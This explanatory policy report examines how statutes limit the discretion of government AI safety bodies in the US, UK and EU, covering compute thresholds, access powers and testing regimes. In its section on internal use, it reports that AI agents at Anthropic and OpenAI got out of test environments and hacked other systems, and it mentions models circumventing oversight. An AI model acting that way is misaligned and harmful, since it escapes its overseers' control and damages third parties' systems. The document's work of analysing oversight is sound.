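# Statutory limits on the discretion of government AI safety bodies

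## Government AI safety bodies and what it means to limit their discretion

Government AI safety bodies are public offices that examine advanced artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. These bodies test models, often before public release, and report their findings to governments and developers. Legislatures decide whether they may also demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one, and those decisions have so far differed widely.

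Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, so the law needs a way to identify them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designate "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can use its own training records to check whether a model meets the bill's criterion, but it needs the government's help to check the order's.

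### Three bodies and their legal footing

The American body is CAISI, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's term for AI. This report uses the shorter name, CAISI.

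CAISI can examine unreleased models only by agreement with their developers, who may decline to sign. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the task of making these voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, as the news outlet Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

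The executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House declared the framework final on 3 August but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

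CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer also counted half of a two-year $10 million loan, for a total of about $15 million that year. By its count, the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The loan accounts for most of the difference between the two budget comparisons.

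No statute establishes CAISI. The executive branch created it and can therefore redirect or close it. Several bills would establish it in law. Four senators from both parties introduced one, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House counterpart is H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

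The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a director, a list of duties and $20 million a year, perhaps doubling its budget. It would also deny the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the centre could not compel anything. The director could define which systems count as frontier systems and choose whether to publish an evaluation. No government, federal or local, could regulate an activity using the information that developers hand over about it. The whole section would secure CAISI's existence for five years after enactment and then lapse. FedScoop reported that Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, and that he offered an amendment for that sum in committee and then withdrew it.

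Congress has not passed either bill. The Russian daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November Obernolte still hoped the House would approve the summer's AI legislation, which includes a statutory CAISI, before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more money and better connections inside government, but it too lacks legal power. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would receive information on a voluntary basis.

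Keir Starmer's government planned to change part of this. Its bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length public body, according to press reports summarised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The think tank wanted a statutory institute but opposed making it a regulator, arguing that with regulatory power it would lose the trust its work with industry depends on. This is a serious argument for separating testing from enforcement, but a weaker one for having no enforcer at all. The think tank did not use it to argue against having any enforcer, and accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI.

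The bill never appeared. As of September 2026, the UK had no comprehensive AI statute and the new prime minister Andy Burnham's government had made no move towards one, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but backbench bills rarely become law without government support. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

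Voluntary access proved weak in the same year, when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from American frontier models. The British institute had no statutory right to invoke against the block. Narayan announced in October that testing had resumed, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A body can still have influence without legal power. Transformer observed that OpenAI's technical documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

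The EU AI Office is the only one of the three bodies whose requests are backed by statute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the Office, which is part of the Commission, exercises those powers or prepares their use. The Commission may demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it may call on a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 a provider that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

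American developers can still face restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. A legislature that withholds power from its expert body may leave that power with other officials, who act under statutes that were not written for AI models.

### Discretion, rules and standards

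Discretion is the range of decisions that an official may lawfully make on the same facts. An official has no discretion where the law permits only one decision. Legislators widen or narrow that range partly by choosing between rules and standards, and the FRONTIER Act has clear examples of both.

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before a case arises. One example is the bill's compute threshold, the number of training operations above which the bill applies to a model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ falls inside, and no official has to judge which is more dangerous.

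A standard is a legal command whose content someone decides when applying it. The bill's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The bill gives no numbers for comparing benefits with risk. For example, a model might offer benefits worth $50 million and have some chance of contributing to an incident costing $10 billion. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million and the model passes, but if it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million and the model fails. Competent evaluators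 could differ by that much because they have no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

Rules do not remove all discretion, because someone must be able to change the threshold. Section 3(f) of the bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise the compute threshold by regulation. Two Under Secretaries could lawfully reach different decisions on the same evidence, with one leaving it at 10²⁶ and the other raising it to 10²⁷. The bill would limit this discretion. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, would have to aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, and would have to review the figure at least every two years and publish the reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

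### The powers at issue and the ways to bound them

An AI safety body might hold any of three powers. The first is access, which lets it obtain a model or documents about the model. The second is testing, perhaps with the model's safeguards off. The third is restriction, which lets it delay a model's release, attach conditions, or order the developer to suspend or withdraw the model.

The power to demand access to a model or documents and the power to restrict a model deserve separate treatment because misusing them causes different harms. A needless demand for documents takes some of a developer's staff time and creates a small risk of a leak. A needless restriction harms everyone who would have used the model, while a failure to restrict a dangerous one could lead to deaths. Restriction also depends on access, because officials who cannot see or test a model have little basis for restricting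 it. A legislature could reasonably allow wide discretion over access and much less over restriction.

For any of the three, a statute can set limits of six kinds:

- Scope settles which models, developers and activities the power reaches. The FRONTIER Act's outside safety assessments, for instance, would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
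- A trigger is the fact or event that must exist before the agency may use the power, such as an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- A finding is a written conclusion of fact, with reasons, that the agency must reach before it acts. Before licensing an independent verification organisation (a private body that assesses developers' safety practices), the Under Secretary would have to find that it had shown its independence from the AI industry.
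- Procedure prescribes the steps on the way to a decision, such as publishing a draft regulation and taking public comments on it.
- A time limit ends an order or a power on a set date, or makes the agency decide by one. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
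- Review allows a court or another independent body to set the decision aside. The White House order of 2 June, by contrast, creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

A strong limit on discretion does not always make up for a weak one elsewhere. For example, a narrow trigger protects developers very little if nobody outside the agency can check whether the triggering event happened.

### The FRONTIER Act

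The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill, not yet law, that would bring many of these powers and limits together in one American statute. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the part on frontier safety on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

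The bill would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

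The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original draft could be put back together for a floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

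Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues noted on 1 December. The new version would override only those state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of these reported changes concerns the emergency order. The bill also has competitors, including a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Any bill that passes will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The following sections describe the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July 2026, and Trahan's version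 may differ.

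## Which models and activities the agency may reach

Scope is the first limit on an agency's discretion, because officials cannot use it on a model that their statute does not cover. The main frontier AI laws set their scope by training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and in the FRONTIER Act, and the laws differ on who may change it.

Compute appeals to legislators because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests, and found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, well before there is a finished model to test.

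### Who may change the number

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its numerical threshold in the statute, so only the Legislature can change it. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the state's Department of Technology a purely advisory role. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update the act's definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the act's purposes. A California State Assembly analysis described the department's role as offering guidance to the Legislature.

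The department therefore has no discretion over scope, so there is a delay in correcting the threshold whenever it proves wrong. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It conceded in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

California had earlier considered giving an agency much more freedom under SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One version of the bill initially set the thresholds for coverage at 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. From 2027, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute threshold itself, according to a California State Assembly analysis of that version. The cost threshold would have remained, so the division could not have covered a newly trained model that cost $100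 million or less, however low it set the compute threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. This rule fits poorly with the criteria beside it in section 3(f), which require the Under Secretary to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

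Reasonable arguments support a rule that lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. If models trained with 10²⁶ operations prove harmless, or if defences against them improve, a higher threshold spares their developers pointless work. Congress would also know that the agency could not extend its own reach. But if those models, or smaller ones, prove more dangerous than Congress expected, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold and could only ask for a new law.

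SB 53 also calls for a definition that identifies models at the frontier, while the FRONTIER Act calls for one that identifies models presenting catastrophic risk. These aims could require opposite changes to a threshold in the same year. A threshold meant to identify the frontier should rise if the largest training runs grow tenfold, but one meant to identify danger should fall if a dangerous capability becomes cheaper to train.

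Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission may accept or reject.

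The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the number, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on capability tests;
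- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives these criteria no weights, so two Commissions could lawfully reach different decisions about the same small model. A provider with new reasons can ask for reassessment six months after designation. The Commission may raise or lower the number by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

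This makes the European scope wider and more discretionary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The regime may have a gap, however, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A cheap model in 2028 that merely equals the best models of 2026 might not qualify, even if it would help someone build a weapon just as much as they did. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact.

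### Testing the number against the models of 2026

A disclosure by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has cast doubt on the American figure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the models below that figure set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

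The American definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the company's figure includes this stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside both definitions, though many might have crossed the line if the figure had left reinforcement learning out.

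The EU's AI Act counts more compute than either American text. Recital 111 includes the compute a developer spends on synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. Neither American text mentions this compute.

Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov noted that its Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under both American texts, since training one frontier model is enough. The duties that apply to individual models would still not cover its smaller ones. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于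 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

The episode also weakens a common argument for a compute threshold, that anyone can apply it. Developers can apply it to their own models, but they keep their figures secret from competitors. Nesov had estimated that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in initial training, but now thinks that several Opus models used fewer than 10²⁶. A regulator without access to training records could make the same mistake.

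Even an accurate count of operations depends partly on engineering choices that have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Under both American texts, every integer or floating-point operation counts equally, whatever its precision. According to Nesov, older Nvidia chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and the new Rubin chips about 4.4 times as fast. An 8-bit training run could therefore have about 4.4 times as many counted operations as a 16-bit run that used the same Rubin chips for the same number of days.

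Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers. IT之家 reported that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden competitors, although nobody outside the companies can check the comparison. The Under Secretary could not adopt the proposal under section 3(f), so Congress would have to write it into the bill.

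### How quickly a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. To measure the effect of compute alone, they compared Meta's Llama models within families that each used a single training recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 units on their scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained a further 0.297 units a year that extra compute did not explain. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

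At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. The table compares this with an older estimate of threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used, and with the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
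|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 50× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with less than 3 per cent of the threshold compute by the time the Under Secretary's first two-yearly review fell due. The compute needed would fall below even the European threshold after about 15 months.

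These figures are shaky. They rest on three Llama families of four models each, and the estimates for individual families range from about fourfold to twentyfold. The full range starts at 1×, which would mean no efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. Their scale measures average performance on benchmarks, and the compute needed for skill at hacking or biology could fall faster or more slowly than the average. They excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, so the estimate does not cover one of the ways to catch up with less compute.

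The direction of this trend is much better supported than its speed. Kaplan's disclosure is separate evidence for the direction, since some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that anyone who monitors compute must either start with broad coverage or broaden it over time. Section 3(f) allows the agency only to narrow its coverage.

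A defender of the 10²⁶ threshold could reply that new dangers appear first in the largest models, so governments will have had a year or two to prepare before cheaper models catch up. This is a good reason to watch the largest models most closely, but not to stop an agency from addressing a known danger in smaller ones. The argument also works only if the threshold covers the models that make the largest advances.

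Some developers have looked for a better measure than a count of operations. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text once its initial training is complete. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Because perplexity measures the result of training, it would reflect algorithmic improvements that the count misses.

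A limit based on pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.876, lower and therefore better than the 0.902 of the company's o3. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A loss limit would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can create its own safety problems. A count of operations at least includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

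### Revenue and spending tiers

Both American texts narrow their heaviest duties further by the size of the developer. SB 53 calls a frontier developer large if its annual gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers, which it measures over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
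|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Risk plan, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

A developer must pass both tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $8 billion on training, kept its models for its own use and earned $20 million would not count as large under either the FRONTIER Act or SB 53. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford an audit, but a poor measure of the danger from a model that the developer does not sell.

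The leading companies will easily meet the bill's spending tests. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, although some of that presumably paid for serving customers, which the bill does not list as development spending. It is harder to tell whether the companies trailing them will meet the tests, because computing costs are falling quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improvements provide about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain from better algorithms, that cuts the computing cost of a given capability almost eightfold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $130 million after a year and $16 million after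 two.

The one-way rule in section 3(f) also covers these dollar figures. It makes more sense here because inflation alone will bring smaller firms into a tier that Congress meant for larger ones, and raising the figures corrects for that.

### Internal use and research

A statute can also limit an agency by activity, for example by covering only the models that a developer releases. Both American texts, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, also cover a developer's internal use of its models. Under SB 53, a large developer's published risk plan must address internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar quarterly duty and extend the independent assessments of very large developers to internal use.

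The coverage is still incomplete. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, and both texts define deployment as making the model available to someone else. Developers therefore don't have to publish a report on a model they keep within the company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run, before internal use and before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, which is the step that worries Amodei and Kaplan most. A law that applied only from release would not cover that step.

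The EU's AI Act is less clear about this stage, and the uncertainty now matters in practice. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026).

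Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, which favours the companies when they test an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into someone else's computers is plainly acting outside the laboratory. But an accidental escape does not easily fit Article 3's definition of real-world testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act.

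The Act's reach may depend largely on whether the agents ran on models already on sale. If they did, the provider already had a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the exemption for work before release is much harder to invoke. If the agents ran on unreleased models and the exemption holds, a company could keep its most capable model outside the Act as long as it did not sell the model or put it into service.

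The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control of a frontier model, while SB 53 requires one only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. A developer might still argue that the federal duty doesn't apply to a model in testing, because the bill covers only models that someone makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce". Neither the bill nor SB 53 would require a report for a model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

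## What the agency may see and test

Officials need to find out what a model covered by a statute can do, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence. What a safety body can learn therefore depends on what the law lets it demand. The rules on what officials may do with the material afterwards also affect how freely companies answer.

### Forms of access

Officials can learn about a model in six main ways, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

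- Published reports cost a developer little, because it writes them itself. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the report on each new model would include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers could redact trade secrets but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.
- Internal documents, such as test logs and safety memos, can reveal problems that the developer left out of its public account. They can also reveal its plans and methods.
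- Interviews let officials ask staff about worries that nobody wrote down. An employee may also give away more than the officials had any right to demand.
- Queries to the running model usually go through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets outside software use the model while it stays on the developer's machines. Testers learn more if the developer turns off the safeguards, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that a determined user could still unlock.
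- Source code contains the programs that train and run the model, including techniques that a competitor would like to copy.
- Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its developer and train away its safeguards.

Less intrusive access can be more useful. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, officials would learn more from querying it with the safeguards off than from spending months reading source code. They need the weights mainly to retrain the model and see whether hidden abilities emerge, or to study its internal workings. The risk of theft is much lower when officials work with the weights on the developer's own machines than when they take a copy away, so a statute can sensibly allow the first and restrict the second.

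### The European Union's powers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request the records that the Act already requires a provider to keep. It may also request additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

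The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on either of two grounds. The Office may check compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks without requesting documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

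A panel of scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must give facts and reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also requires a simple majority of members to vote for it, or 31 of the 60 experts described on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

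Under the EU AI Act, alerts from the scientific panel do little to limit the AI Office's discretion. The Office does not have to act on an alert, and it can investigate without one, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as an example of when it may evaluate a model for systemic risk. It can therefore examine any model in the systemic-risk category without first showing specific grounds for suspicion, although it must give reasons when it requests access.

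Article 92 is vague about the depth of access. It mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) resolved this in the Commission's favour. Access may extend to weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspecting and modifying the system's state while it runs, and may include every level of access that the provider's employees have. A provider could argue in court that this exceeds Article 92, but the article's broad wording would make that difficult. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

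Neither Article 91 nor Article 92, however, lets the Commission summon a provider's employees for interviews. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" about internal testing and safeguards before a formal request, but the articles set no penalty for a provider that declines.

The regulation also lets the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that would record the officials' use of the model. This helps protect the evaluation, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to answer them safely. But the logs are also the best evidence of whether officials kept to their stated purpose. The Commission may use this power only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The regulation does not require anyone else to keep a record, though an independent custodian could hold a sealed log for a court to open in a dispute.

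### What protects the provider

The AI Act's main limit on access is Article 78, which covers confidentiality. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task. They must protect that data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

A July 2025 article on Oxford Law Blogs argued that Article 78 sets a disproportionately high threshold for regulators, partly because the Act does not define "strictly necessary". But the lack of a definition can also help the agency, because the Commission is the first to decide what is strictly necessary, and a provider that disagrees must sue or risk a fine. The 2026 regulation suggests that the Commission does not feel very constrained, and the planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may show whether it is right.

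Providers also have a right to a hearing, but its timing is uncertain. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, authorities must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. Before deciding, they must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The AI Act applies these rights "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), so a provider might not get ten working days before every demand for access.

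The provider gains stronger rights later, when the Commission proposes a fine. It then has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the Commission's file. It cannot see the file before the findings are issued, so it may know little about the evidence against it during the evaluation.

The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider their ties to any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months and check their security arrangements. The strict-necessity rule applies to the experts too. A provider can object to an expert for stated reasons, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

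### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI tests models under contracts. The agreements it signed in May 2026 cover joint research and assessment before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities.

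Under this arrangement, officials decide what to ask for, developers decide what to grant, and neither has to justify the choice to anyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include all frontier companies. The renegotiation shows that an administration can change the purpose of the testing without asking Congress.

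Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the choice of covered models to the NSA's director rather than the Commerce Department, which already ran a voluntary testing programme. The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

The order leaves most of the remaining terms to its voluntary framework. Access is to be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. These are the right subjects, but the order defines none of the requirements, and the administration has not disclosed the finished framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may keep a copy of a model or use it for its own work.

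Lawyers and journalists have questioned how voluntary the system will remain. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted how extensive a system it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and the review period before release. The technology site TechTarget asked whether companies that hold or want federal contracts could decline in practice. Officials may not need legal power to get access to a company's models if the government is one of its large customers.

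### Compulsory testing under the Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much stricter system in September 2025. Their bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, developers would have to hand over source code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. No one could release a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

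The bill does not set a safety standard that a model must meet. It would not stop a developer that cooperated fully from releasing a model after terrible test results. The results would go into a report to the developer and into the department's annual recommendations to Congress, which could include licensing or even nationalisation.

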